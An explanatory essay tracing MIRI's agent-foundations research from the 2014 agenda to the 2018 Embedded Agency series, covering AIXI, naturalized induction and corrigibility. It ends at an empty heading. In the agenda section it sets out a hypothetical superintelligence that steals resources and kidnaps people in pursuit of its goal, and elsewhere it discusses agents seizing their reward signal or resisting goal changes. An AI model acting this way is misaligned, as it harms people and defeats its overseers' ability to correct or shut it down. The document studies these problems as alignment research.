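# From MIRI's 2014 Highly Reliable Agent Design Agenda to the 2018 Embedded Agency Framing

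## The two research programs and the model of the agent they reject

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of such systems. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning them with humane values would be a problem in its own right. The institute took its present name in 2013, and from then until 2018 it mainly researched the mathematics underlying that problem. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy also dates MIRI's turn to highly theoretical work to 2013. Both research programs compared here date from those years.

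The 2014 agenda is a technical report by Nate Soares and Benja (later Benya) Fallenstein, which MIRI released in December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they sort the open problems they consider tractable into six topics under three challenges. Each topic has a supporting paper. A revised version is titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In a July 2016 note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI explained that it changed the title to distinguish this agenda from a second one, on machine learning, that it was about to start.

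Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* in 2018 as a series of posts, in a hand-drawn version and a longer written one. The series has an introduction, four parts and a closing post, *Embedded Curiosities*, dated November 8, 2018. According to MIRI's bibliography page for the series, also titled *Embedded Agency*, a lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019, and the authors substantially updated every version in August 2020. MIRI has since given up this line of research. Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that the institute had eliminated its Agent Foundations team.

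Soares and Fallenstein, and later Demski and Garrabrant, explain what they are looking for by starting from the best-developed mathematical theory of an ideal agent, which they think does not fit. That theory consists of a theory of prediction and a theory of action built on it.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published the theory of prediction in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015), one of the agenda's six supporting papers, explains it using a universe with two parts, an agent and an environment. On every turn the environment sends the agent one bit. Before the next bit arrives, the agent must give a probability that it will be a 1.

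Solomonoff's agent considers every program that could be printing the bits. (Formally, these are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, each with an output tape it cannot rewind.) A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This rule is a version of Ockham's razor. One argument for it is that there are $2^N$ possible descriptions of $N$ bits, so any particular long one deserves less credence than a short one. When a bit arrives, the agent eliminates every program that would have printed something else. The probability it assigns to the next bit being a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs about to print a 1.

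Suppose there were only three programs: a 3-bit program that prints zeros forever, a 5-bit program that alternates 0101…, and a 6-bit program that repeats 001001…. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. The first observation is a 0, which is consistent with all three. Only the alternating program prints a 1 next, and it holds 2/11 of the total weight, so the agent gives a 1 a probability of about 18%. The second observation is also a 0, which rules out the alternating program. Now only the 6-bit program prints a 1 next, and it holds 1/9 of the remaining weight. If the third observation is a 1, that rules out the zeros program too, and the agent is certain of everything that follows.

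The real procedure runs over infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out, if only because no general method can tell whether a program will ever print its next bit. But Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the ideal agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the bits come from a computable probability distribution.

Soares separates the problem from this solution by writing down a score for any predictor $A$ whatever:

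$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

Here $M$ ranges over the possible environments, $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of $M$ in bits, and $S_M(A)$ is the predictor's score on $M$, which is higher the more probability it gave to the bits that occurred. The formula depends on decisions about what counts as an environment, how to score a prediction, and how much weight to give each environment. Soares and Fallenstein want the same decisions made for an agent inside the environment, where Solomonoff's answers no longer apply.

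### AIXI

In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory of induction from prediction to action with an ideal agent he named AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a combination of sequential decision theory, which specifies how to act when the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's induction, which assigns probabilities when they are unknown.

Time runs in cycles from 1 to $m$, the end of the agent's life. In cycle $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in one line, which is easier to read as two. The first part gives a weight $W$ to a history $h$, meaning every observation and reward from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, when the agent's complete list of actions is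 $\mathbf{a}$:

$$W(h \mid \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,\mathbf{a})\,=\,h} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$q$ is a program that represents one guess about the environment, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its Solomonoff weight. $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program. It runs $q$ on the actions and prints the resulting observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that print exactly $h$, and their total weight is the weight AIXI gives that history. A program that gets the first $k-1$ cycles wrong contributes nothing, since those cycles have already happened, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way.

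The second part uses these weights to pick the action:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\,W(h \mid \mathbf{a})$$

The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. This total is multiplied by the weight, so a possible future counts for more if it has more reward and if simpler programs lead to it. Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the bracket. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action available at that point. A chess program looks ahead in the same way, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of taking an average. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI performs that action, receives $o_k$ and $r_k$, and computes everything again.

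In the last cycle only one choice is left, so the formula can be worked out by hand. Suppose two programs have survived, one 10 bits long and the other 12. If the 10-bit program is right, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives nothing. If the 12-bit program is right, left gives nothing and right gives 3. Left scores $1 \times 2^{-10}$ and right scores $3 \times 2^{-12}$, which is three quarters as much, so AIXI presses left. It would press right if the reward there were 5 instead of 3.

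Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and adds that it is more a definition than an algorithm. AIXI is only limit-computable, which means a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the correct action, but there would be no way to tell when it had settled. Simplified versions do run, and one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

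### Alexei and the four assumptions

Demski and Garrabrant also begin with a game. Their example of an agent to which the theory applies is Alexei, who is playing a video game. They call such an agent dualistic, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. "Cartesian" means the same thing.

Alexei has four properties that are easy to overlook. He interacts with the game only through fixed channels, the screen and the buttons. He is bigger than the game, in that he can hold all of it in his head, or every game it might be. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is outside the game and nothing he wants to achieve in it depends on how his mind works. He is made of different stuff from the game, so nothing on the screen can damage or rebuild him.

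AIXI has all four properties, and each one is visible in the formula. Only $a$, $o$ and $r$ pass between agent and environment. The sum over $q$ includes every computable environment, and the agent runs all of them. No symbol stands for the agent itself. The machinery that computes the $\arg\max$ appears nowhere in $q$, so no event in the environment can interfere with it. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning that it exchanges signals with that environment. In the 2014 agenda and Embedded Agency, the word instead means that the agent is a physical part of the thing it is trying to predict and change.

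At one point Hutter imagines ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with an AIXI brain. The camera and microphone supply the observations, the actions go to the limbs and a loudspeaker, and the reward depends partly on battery level. Suppose such a robot stands in a closed room, with its computer in its chest.

The first problem is that a robot can affect its environment outside its channels, as in Soares's Heating Up game. A robot faces a box of prizes. Action P takes one prize and earns a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and earns 10, but working out how to perform X takes an enormous computation, and the box contains a thermometer that destroys all the prizes if the robot gets too hot. The robot's computation therefore affects the room through heat, whatever its motors do. In the formula, $U$ receives only the list of actions, so two robots that send the same command to their arms must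 get the same result, even if one found the command in a second and the other ran its processor hot for an hour. Soares concludes that no choice of environment and agent within Hutter's framework can represent this game.

A robot in a room is also smaller than the room. A complete model of the room would have to include the robot's computer, the model running on it, and so on without end. Soares shows that limiting the computation each hypothesis can use does not solve this problem. If the robot considers a thousand candidate programs and runs each for up to a million steps per turn, its own computation can take a billion steps per turn. A program that reproduces the room must reproduce the robot's computation too, so it needs at least that many steps, which is more than any candidate is allowed. None of the robot's hypotheses therefore matches the true room, and the robot, in Soares's phrase,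 assigns "zero probability to its own existence."

Alexei can also leave himself out of his plans. The AIXI formula does this by assuming, at each later max, that whoever chooses in the next cycle will use the same rule, equally well, for the same rewards. That assumption may fail for a robot if a technician is due to install new software in it overnight. The robot's plan to fetch something tomorrow is only as good as its prediction of what it will do then, and that prediction requires a model of its own workings. Hutter lists self-awareness among the traits of intelligence and defines it technically as having and using a model of oneself that includes parts of one's own algorithm. He leaves open whether AIXI has it.

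The last assumption fails if the robot can reach its own hardware. It could pull out a cable and stop thinking, or add memory and think better. The formula represents neither possibility. It sums over histories of full length, up to cycle $m$, so in every future the agent considers, it still exists to receive observations and choose actions. Hutter expects an AIXI robot to improve itself because that would increase its reward, but the $\arg\max$ is already exact, so a better chip would not change it.

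The critics' case against AIXI does not rest on how much computation it needs, and it is meant to apply even if nobody would run AIXI and practical systems will have cruder and different faults. Soares expects that a correct account of an agent inside its world would "almost certainly" be uncomputable too, and he wants it for the concepts it would supply. Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI is an idealization but object that it idealizes the wrong situation. The working versions play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and poker, which does not count against the critics because these games put the agent in Alexei's situation, where all four assumptions hold.

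### The same problems under different headings

The contrast between an agent outside its world and an agent inside it predates the 2018 Embedded Agency. In the first version of the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent "embedded within and computed by a complex universe" and criticize Solomonoff and Hutter for separating agent from environment. The abstract of Soares's paper, which MIRI published in *New report* (January 2015), refers to an environment "larger than the agent." The bibliography of Embedded Agency includes both Soares's paper and Hutter's 2012 article.

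Most of the individual problems also appear in both texts, under different headings. In the comments on *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the 2018 series, a commenter writing as the lead of MIRI's agent foundations team called the new text "basically a refactoring of Agent Foundations." Programmers use "refactoring" to mean reorganizing code without changing what it does. The commenter also claimed a real difference, that the problems used to look independent of one another and now surround one central mystery.

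The simplest way to see what changed between the 2014 agenda and the 2018 framing is to trace each problem from the earlier text to the later one, noting any that appear, disappear or change meaning. The reasons for grouping the problems need a separate comparison, because two authors can agree on every problem but disagree about why they belong together, and that disagreement can affect which problem looks urgent. If the new framing mattered to research, people should have proved or attempted things after 2018 that the old headings would not have led them to. If they kept working on the same questions with the same methods, only the presentation changed, even if it made the subject much clearer to newcomers.

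## Naturalized induction, 2013 to 2015

In December 2013, about a year before Soares and Fallenstein released the agenda, Rob Bensinger began a series of posts about its questions on prediction on LessWrong, an online forum. Yudkowsky had first set out the ideas on Facebook, and Bensinger expanded them and added his own arguments. Bensinger called the problem naturalized induction. Induction here means predicting new data from old. Naturalizing it means defining it for a reasoner that can treat its own computations as processes in the world.

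### The color predictor

The first post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, concerns an imaginary agent named Cai that sees only cyan, magenta and yellow, in groups of four. So far Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next group.

Cai starts out believing that its world is a three-by-three grid of tiles, that each tile is black, white or gray, and that fixed rules change each tile at every step depending on its neighbors. It thinks it is the black tile in the middle. It also guesses that the four colors in a group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

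Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit everything Cai has seen. In hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta. Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades at each step, but a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white one. Hypothesis B has only the swapping rule but makes Cai's eyesight odder, since a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

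Running both sets of rules gives the grids below, where w, g and b stand for white, gray and black. Each entry shows the top row and then the middle row. The bottom row is black throughout.

| Step | Cai sees | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | www / wbg | www / wbg |
| 2 | CYYY | wwg / wbw | wwg / wbw |
| 3 | CYCM | wbw / wbg | wgw / wbg |
| 4 | CYYY | wwg / wbw | gwg / wbw |
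| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | wbw / wbg | wgw / gbg |

At step 3 Cai sees cyan to the north. Under hypothesis A that tile has turned black, while under hypothesis B it is gray and Cai misperceives it. B's grid therefore has an extra gray tile, which reaches Cai's western side at step 5, so the two hypotheses finally predict different colors.

Neither grid contains any colors. To learn from seeing CYCM, Cai needs to know how probable CYCM would be if a given grid were the real one. Cai can't work that out from a description of tiles without a belief that connects gray with magenta, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis. A has complicated physics and a simple bridge, while B has simple physics and a complicated bridge. Cai would therefore choose B if it preferred only simple physics, and A if it preferred only simple bridges.

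A reasoner therefore needs to penalize both kinds of complexity sensibly. If elaborate bridges carried no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. If the penalty were too large, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

Bensinger objects to avoiding the problem by hard-coding one permanent translation between tiles and colors, because designers don't know the right translation with certainty and it may change when the hardware does. An agent also needs bridges to its own machinery. An AI that examined its own transistors under a microscope would see positive and negative voltages, but would still have to work out which corresponded to the 1 it was aware of and which to the 0.

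### Monists and Cartesians

Bensinger's short follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, addressed the worry that a separate category of belief for bridges seems dualist. If the world is purely physical, an agent that understood it completely might be expected to need no bridges. Bensinger answered that a learner needs one process that brings in data and another that the data can change, though both can run on the same physical stuff. Without incoming data, Cai's picture of the world would never change. Without beliefs, it would see colors but expect nothing. If it had both but no bridge, it would collect observations and never use them.

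*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) uses TALE-SPIN, a program from 1976, to show what happens when an agent has too few distinctions. TALE-SPIN wrote stories by working out how characters would respond to problems. In one story, Henry Ant falls into a river and his nearby friend Bill Bird rescues him. The program treated falling as being moved by a character named gravity, so gravity had to be in the river too. Gravity drowned because it had no friends and couldn't swim.

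Solomonoff's and Hutter's agents make the opposite mistake. Bensinger pictures the agent and its environment as two computers, Alice and Everett, that take turns sending a bit to the other's input tape. Everett can send Alice discouraging bits, but he can't edit her memory or destroy her. Bensinger writes that, more realistically, Alice would be a subsystem of Everett, governed by the same laws.

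Cai could then infer that it should protect itself. Suppose it wants as many gray tiles as possible and believes that the tile on its left side is its sensor. If the sensor fails, Cai will act on worse information and there will be fewer gray tiles, so Cai protects the sensor. The same reasoning extends to the parts of Cai that hold its goals or drive its movements, so programmers don't have to give it a separate fear of each kind of damage.

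### The anvil

The fourth post, *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, discusses AIXI and what Yudkowsky calls the anvil problem, in which an AIXI robot rewarded for scientific exploration drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The AIXI formula includes only futures in which the agent keeps receiving observations. Bensinger argues that a larger set of hypotheses would not help much.

1. A Solomonoff reasoner's hypotheses are programs that print its data, and they go on printing forever.
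2. Destruction would end the data. The reasoner can predict a black screen or a reward of zero after the anvil falls, but those are more data.
3. Suppose its designers admit programs that halt. An instruction to halt when the anvil lands takes extra bits, so a program with that instruction starts with less weight than the same program without it.
4. Until the anvil lands, both programs predict the same observations. No evidence can change their relative weight.
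5. The reasoner will therefore expect to go on receiving data, however much it has seen and however fast it computes.

If the halting instruction takes 20 bits, for instance, the odds against it start at about a million to one and have not changed when the anvil falls.

Modification is different because the obstacle is in how AIXI chooses actions. The formula assumes that the same calculation will choose every later action, using a complete memory of the past. If AIXI were given a sensor that read AIXI's memory chips, it would learn to predict the sensor's readings but would still choose actions as if nothing done to the chips could make it forget.

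AIXI can't get around this by simulating itself, because it is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all computable. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, is too large to be one of its own hypotheses, like the robot in Soares's example.

The step about halting is less secure than the others. A program that models the whole room and reports what reaches the camera must still output something once the camera is gone, and nothing guarantees that a continued view of the room is the simplest output. One commenter on the first post described this case, in which AIXI would have found a rule that locates its own machine in the modeled world and reads off the inputs. If the machine no longer exists, the rule yields no value, so AIXI must switch to some other model of its inputs, and its behavior depends on what that model predicts. Yudkowsky agreed with nearly all of this. The remaining criticism is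 weaker, namely that AIXI has no reliable expectation about the anvil. Bensinger seems to accept this in *The Problem with AIXI*, where he says it is hard to tell what AIXI would expect to see after the blow.

### Whether experience could teach it

The last post is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who wants to keep Solomonoff induction and fix AIXI's behavior. Her best idea is to train AIXI by having a person press a button to punish it whenever it lifts an anvil or walks toward a cliff. She argues that an ideal predictor should generalize from a few such lessons to new dangers.

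Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, replies that AIXI would learn to predict the trainer, so it would have no reason to avoid a danger the trainer couldn't recognize. AIXI would notice that the trainer's hand moved toward the button before each punishment and, as a good experimenter, would want to see what happened at the cliff edge when nobody was there. Small punishments also wouldn't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.

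Xia then proposes a special symbol for death that no other symbol may follow. It would be easy to define, but AIXI would have no past experience of it and so no reason to expect it. She points out that a predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever, so endless zeros can sometimes be the natural continuation. Bensinger accepts the example but doubts that a robot's experience up to the cliff would ever be so regular, since every earlier run of zeros had ended.

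Commenters went further than Xia. One, V_V, argued under *Bridge Collapse* that Bensinger had conflated two problems. The first is how to learn in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who study agents that learn from rewards, know this problem well but often assume that no mistake is permanent. V_V thought it had no general solution without prior knowledge or supervision. The second problem is how to plan when actions may change the agent. V_V considered this easier, since computable relatives of AIXI could represent themselves as part of the environment. V_V added that people also start out as intuitive dualists, and that many change their minds when they see how drugs and injuries affect thought.

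Bensinger conceded that behavior is what ultimately matters, and wrote that there would be no need to give up Solomonoff induction if some crude patch made the agent's false beliefs harmless. But he doubted that anyone could find a patch general enough, because the agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions of its thinking, not just that it can die.

He also showed a draft to three AIXI researchers and posted their comments anonymously. One of them rejected the argument almost entirely. This researcher argued that an end of observations was no different from an endless "black" observation with the worst possible reward, which AIXI can represent, and that no learner can know about anvils before meeting one. The researcher also thought AIXI could handle modification. If a damaged chip caused every command to move the left arm to move the right arm instead after step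 718, AIXI would treat that as one more computable environment and learn to allow for it.

That answers the cases where damage scrambles the calculation's inputs or outputs, but not those where it damages the calculation itself. The researcher acknowledged that AIXI assumes it will always act on its chosen policy.

A commenter called itaibn0 offered a counterexample in which one AIXI runs on several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. When someone destroys the machine in New York, AIXI can no longer receive input or act there. After a few such losses, it could form a sensible estimate of what losing the last machine would mean. Another commenter, lmm, asked how AIXI would get from expecting blank input from a city to expecting its goals to suffer. lmm allowed that AIXI might notice its goals were easier to achieve in cities where its machine still stood, but said it couldn't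 tell that machine apart from a helpful ally. itaibn0 thought noticing the difference was enough, because if losing machines did no harm to its goals, even a naturalized agent shouldn't much mind losing them all. Spreading AIXI over several machines supplies the regular, shrinking series that Bensinger thought a robot's life would lack. This works because AIXI survives the losses it learns from, which a robot with a single body can't do.

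Bensinger told another commenter that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually acquired one. He also has the character Xia complain that Bensinger has no proof that simple universes joined to simple bridges would predict any better, and he calls the worry completely reasonable. The posts describe a fault in one definition of good reasoning but don't supply a replacement.

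### The updateless reply

Other readers thought a replacement for bridges already existed. Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai brought up updateless decision theory, in which an agent never revises its beliefs and instead picks, once, the best rule for turning inputs into actions. A commenter named cousin_it explained how this might remove the need for bridges, and Dai endorsed the explanation. The agent knows its own source code and has a program that might be the whole world. It tries to prove statements such as "if my code responds to inputs in this way, the world turns out like that." To do so, it has to work out which events in the world depend on its code. It would find its own transistors in the process, without needing a separate belief about where they are.

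Yudkowsky agreed that the theory might cover one aspect of bridging. He listed questions it left open, including which universes to consider and with what weights, how an agent could recognize a process equivalent to itself inside one of them, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself. He also asked what would happen when someone attached a new sensor. The updateless agent has chosen a rule for a fixed set of inputs that doesn't include the new sensor's readings.

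The opposing commenter replied that reducing one problem to another that has to be solved anyway amounts to solving the first. Yudkowsky said that at most one aspect of one aspect of the problem had become part of a different unsolved problem. Bensinger proposed that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier than the separate ones, or if people learn something about them from the merger. His test is also fair for the much larger merger of 2018.

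Researchers were still working on bridges in late 2021, when Kosoy and Appel published *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The paper presents a decision theory that they say realizes naturalized induction. The theory's hypotheses cover computations and physical states together. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations a given physical universe runs, so the agent can find itself among them.

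### Soares's two problems

The web page for Bensinger's series recommends one further text, Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Soares's scoring formula requires decisions about which environments to use, how to weight them and how to score. The paper's first problem is how to make these decisions for an agent inside its world.

In Solomonoff induction, any program that prints bits is an environment. An embedded agent's environment must also run the agent, so the definition has to say what makes some part of a running universe that agent. The definition must also limit what universes can be like. In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, a reader worried about building in too much of current physics. Bensinger agreed that this was a real danger, and wrote that designers at the start of the twentieth century might have made their AI unable to think of anything but atoms.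 He was also concerned about worlds that no program can compute, whose simplicity therefore can't be measured by program length.

The simplicity rule affects what the agent believes. Solomonoff's rule favors the shortest program that prints the agent's data. Bensinger wanted to favor the simplest lawful universe in which such data would be likely to arise somewhere. A universe may have very short laws and still need a long description to pick out one robot's camera in it. A rule has to settle how much that second description, the bridge, should count.

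Scoring a predictor is straightforward when it is outside the world it predicts. When an agent is part of that world, the environment might stop it before it finishes its prediction, or run two copies of it that disagree. An agent that can act might also score very well by covering its camera and predicting darkness. Soares left all three decisions open, and anyone making them has to settle what happens in such cases.

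His second problem is about acting well in such a world. AIXI pursues its reward signal. Bensinger had called this preference solipsism, because such an agent would do best to seize control of the signal. The commenter jimrandomh proposed giving the agent goals about its model of the world instead, and Bensinger pointed to a version of AIXI by Alex Mennen that has such goals. He worried that this version might still go wrong, because an agent that doesn't know its camera is a camera might mistake hacking the camera for changing reality.

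Even if an agent's model of the world is correct, its designers still face the problem that Soares calls ontology identification. His example is an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The designers can define diamond as carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, but the agent's model is whatever program best explains its data, and that program may contain no variable for carbon. It may describe fields, or particles smaller than atoms, or use a scheme no physicist has thought of, and the agent has to identify which parts of it correspond to diamond. A bridge hypothesis links the model to the agent's data, whereas ontology identification requires a link between the model and the designers' concepts, and the agent cannot tell from its observations whether it has chosen the link they intended.

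### Reflective oracles

A separate line of work produced theorems about a narrower problem. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI. In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor removed this limitation in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*.

Their agents are programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A question consists of a program $M$, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability $p$. For programs certain to finish with a 0 or a 1, the rule is

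$$O(M,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(M^{O}=1)>p\\ 0 & \text{if } P(M^{O}=1)<p\\ \text{0 or 1, possibly at random} & \text{if } P(M^{O}=1)=p\end{cases}$$

where $M^O$ is the program running with this same oracle. An oracle that obeys the rule for every question is called reflective.

The freedom in the last line prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to print a 1, then prints the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always prints 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program prints 1 half the time. Its probability of printing 1 is then exactly 50%, and the rule allows the oracle to answer at random. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor showed that some oracle can satisfy all such requirements at once.

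An agent can narrow down the probability of its next observation by querying the oracle about the same program with different values of $p$. This allows a version of Solomonoff induction whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. The predictor is also such a program, so it belongs to its own set of hypotheses, and an AIXI agent built on this predictor can consider environments that contain other agents like itself.

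In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If either player could predict the other with certainty, the other would want to change their choice. Each player asks a reflective oracle whether heads is better than tails. The oracle may answer at random when both are equally good, and if it answers heads half the time for each player, heads and tails are equally good for both players. In a companion paper on game theory, Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano found that these agents play Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone.

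No computer could implement the oracle exactly. The work also leaves the anvil problem unsolved. A reflective AIXI can recognize agents as capable as itself in its environment, but it is still outside that environment and exchanges observations and actions with it through a fixed channel. It could model another robot's destruction as an event in the environment, but its own calculation isn't part of that environment, so nothing that happens there can interrupt it.

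### An embedded predictor

By 2015, MIRI's researchers and the people around them had written much of what Demski and Garrabrant would later say about world-models. *Bridge Collapse* describes an agent that is an ordinary part of its environment, made of the same stuff, with a changeable boundary between the two. Soares had added that the environment is larger than the agent. Yudkowsky had connected the subject with self-improvement, telling a commenter that a system's model of how it works is central to changing itself safely.

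Yudkowsky and Bensinger nevertheless treated the neighboring problems as separate work. When readers found naturalized induction too broad, Bensinger defined it as the problem of giving an AI reasonable priors, the beliefs it starts from. He thought Yudkowsky saw keeping preferences stable as the largest obstacle to a safe self-modifying AI, and that this might have little to do with whether the AI understood it was physical. Yudkowsky suggested treating an agent that acquires a new sensor as a successor built by the old agent, and left that case to a different line of research with its own obstacles. Choosing actions belonged to decision theory. Conflict inside the agent hardly came up. Cai, for example, has a sensor, a goal unit and a motor, and an anvil can break any of them, but these parts never have conflicting goals.

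## The 2014 agenda and its list of problems

The 2014 agenda brought these lines of work into one document, though prediction, action and self-improvement still have separate sections. Soares and Fallenstein start from three questions about smarter-than-human AI: how its designers can create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it (highly reliable agent design), how they can formally specify good goals (value specification), and how they can make sure the agent cooperates while they improve its design, since the early versions will contain mistakes (error tolerance).

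### What a designer has to get right

One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a superintelligent system designed to cure cancer, shows why they need three parts. The system steals resources, builds more and more robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people to test treatments on. Its makers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad," but they failed at value specification because they didn't give the system the large body of shared human knowledge that this condition depends on.

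The builders had succeeded in making the machine reliable, because it does pursue a cure. A less reliable machine might have behaved well in every test and then done something pointless or harmful in a situation nobody had foreseen. An error-tolerant machine would have let the builders switch it off when it began stealing, so they could have survived their mistake about the goal.

The agenda divides the work by what a designer must get right. Soares and Fallenstein begin with an architecture that "can at least be aligned with some end goal," because an agent that doesn't dependably pursue any goal can't dependably pursue a good one. Next they want designers to be able to correct the agent. The choice of goals comes last, although it is second in their list of questions. Judging by the headings, the reason for this order may be that high reliability and error tolerance are properties of "agent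 designs," while value specification concerns what the finished design will pursue.

Highly reliable agent design has four topics, and each of the other parts has one. The authors gave it more because they thought reliability raised the most questions that researchers could work on at the time. They call value learning "vital," but describe their section on it as a review of attempts to start making progress.

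The four topics correspond to four things an ideal agent would have to do:

- Under realistic world-models, it learns about the world it belongs to and pursues goals there.
- Under decision theory, it identifies the best action available to it.
- Under logical uncertainty, it reasons well without having time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.
- Under Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, it reasons about agents more intelligent than itself.

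### The fifteen problems

Soares and Fallenstein set fifteen problems apart from the running text, each with a name and one or more questions. They label fourteen technical and one philosophical. Some of the terms are specialized. A counterfactual is a supposition about what would happen if something were otherwise. A complete theory of logic settles every sentence in its language as true or false. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to maximize.

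| Topic | Problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | What prediction problem does an agent face when its environment contains and computes it? |
| | Ontology identification | How can one find the things a goal refers to in a world-model written in other terms? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What method of reasoning about "what would happen if" always identifies an agent's best action? |
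| | Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed decision procedure chose something it does not in fact choose, what would that imply about other algorithms? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited deduction approximate probabilities over complete theories of logic? |
| | Logical priors | What probabilities should such a reasoner start from? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about smarter agents, whose actions it can't compute in advance? |
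| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent gain very high confidence in agents that reason as it does, while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning reflects the fact that an agent is incomplete and may have dangerous flaws? |
| | Utility indifference | Can a utility function let an agent switch preferences on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? |
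| | Domesticity | How can designers safely give an agent an incentive to have little impact on the world? |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system turn sense data into a world-model with several levels of description, in a way that helps with ontology identification? |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can a system find the distinctions that its training data neglect? |
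| | Operator modeling | How can a system extract preferences from a model of its operator that may eventually become arbitrarily accurate? |
| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What ought one to do when uncertain about what one ought to do? |

Soares and Fallenstein's original report of December 2014 lists the same fifteen problems in the same order and with the same wording, apart from the spelling of "world-models."

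The two problems in each of the first four topics are related in different ways. Logical counterfactuals are the part of the general theory of counterfactuals that deals with fixed algorithms. The Löbian obstacle stands in the way of Vingean reflection when the agents use formal logic. Impossible possibilities and logical priors are two parts of one task, since a reasoner needs both a set of possibilities and a probability for each. Naturalized induction and ontology identification have less in common, since an agent could solve the first and still face the second.

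Corrigibility is the broad aim in error tolerance. Soares and Fallenstein describe Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference as a partial solution to one toy version of the corrigibility problem. Domesticity is an alternative, on the reasoning that an agent that changes little in the world can do less damage. The three technical problems of value specification all concern an agent that learns what to value. The philosophical problem arises when the people it learns from don't know what to value themselves.

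The agenda also mentions work that it does not list as a problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider program verification (the mathematical checking of software) crucial, but they leave it out because an active research community already works on it. They mention containment of a dangerous system in half a sentence. They also warn that total control over a superintelligent system could give a few people unprecedented power. They write that designers should therefore serve the common interest as well as the operators' wishes, but they largely leave such questions aside.

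Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, introduced the program in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Muehlhauser, 2015), published that March on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example problems were corrigibility and value learning. Neither belongs to highly reliable agent design, which has eight of the fifteen problems, so readers could come away with a different impression of the program's emphasis. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that a more intuitive list might have given more weight to constraining AI or teaching it values, and that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory.

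### Which problems depend on which

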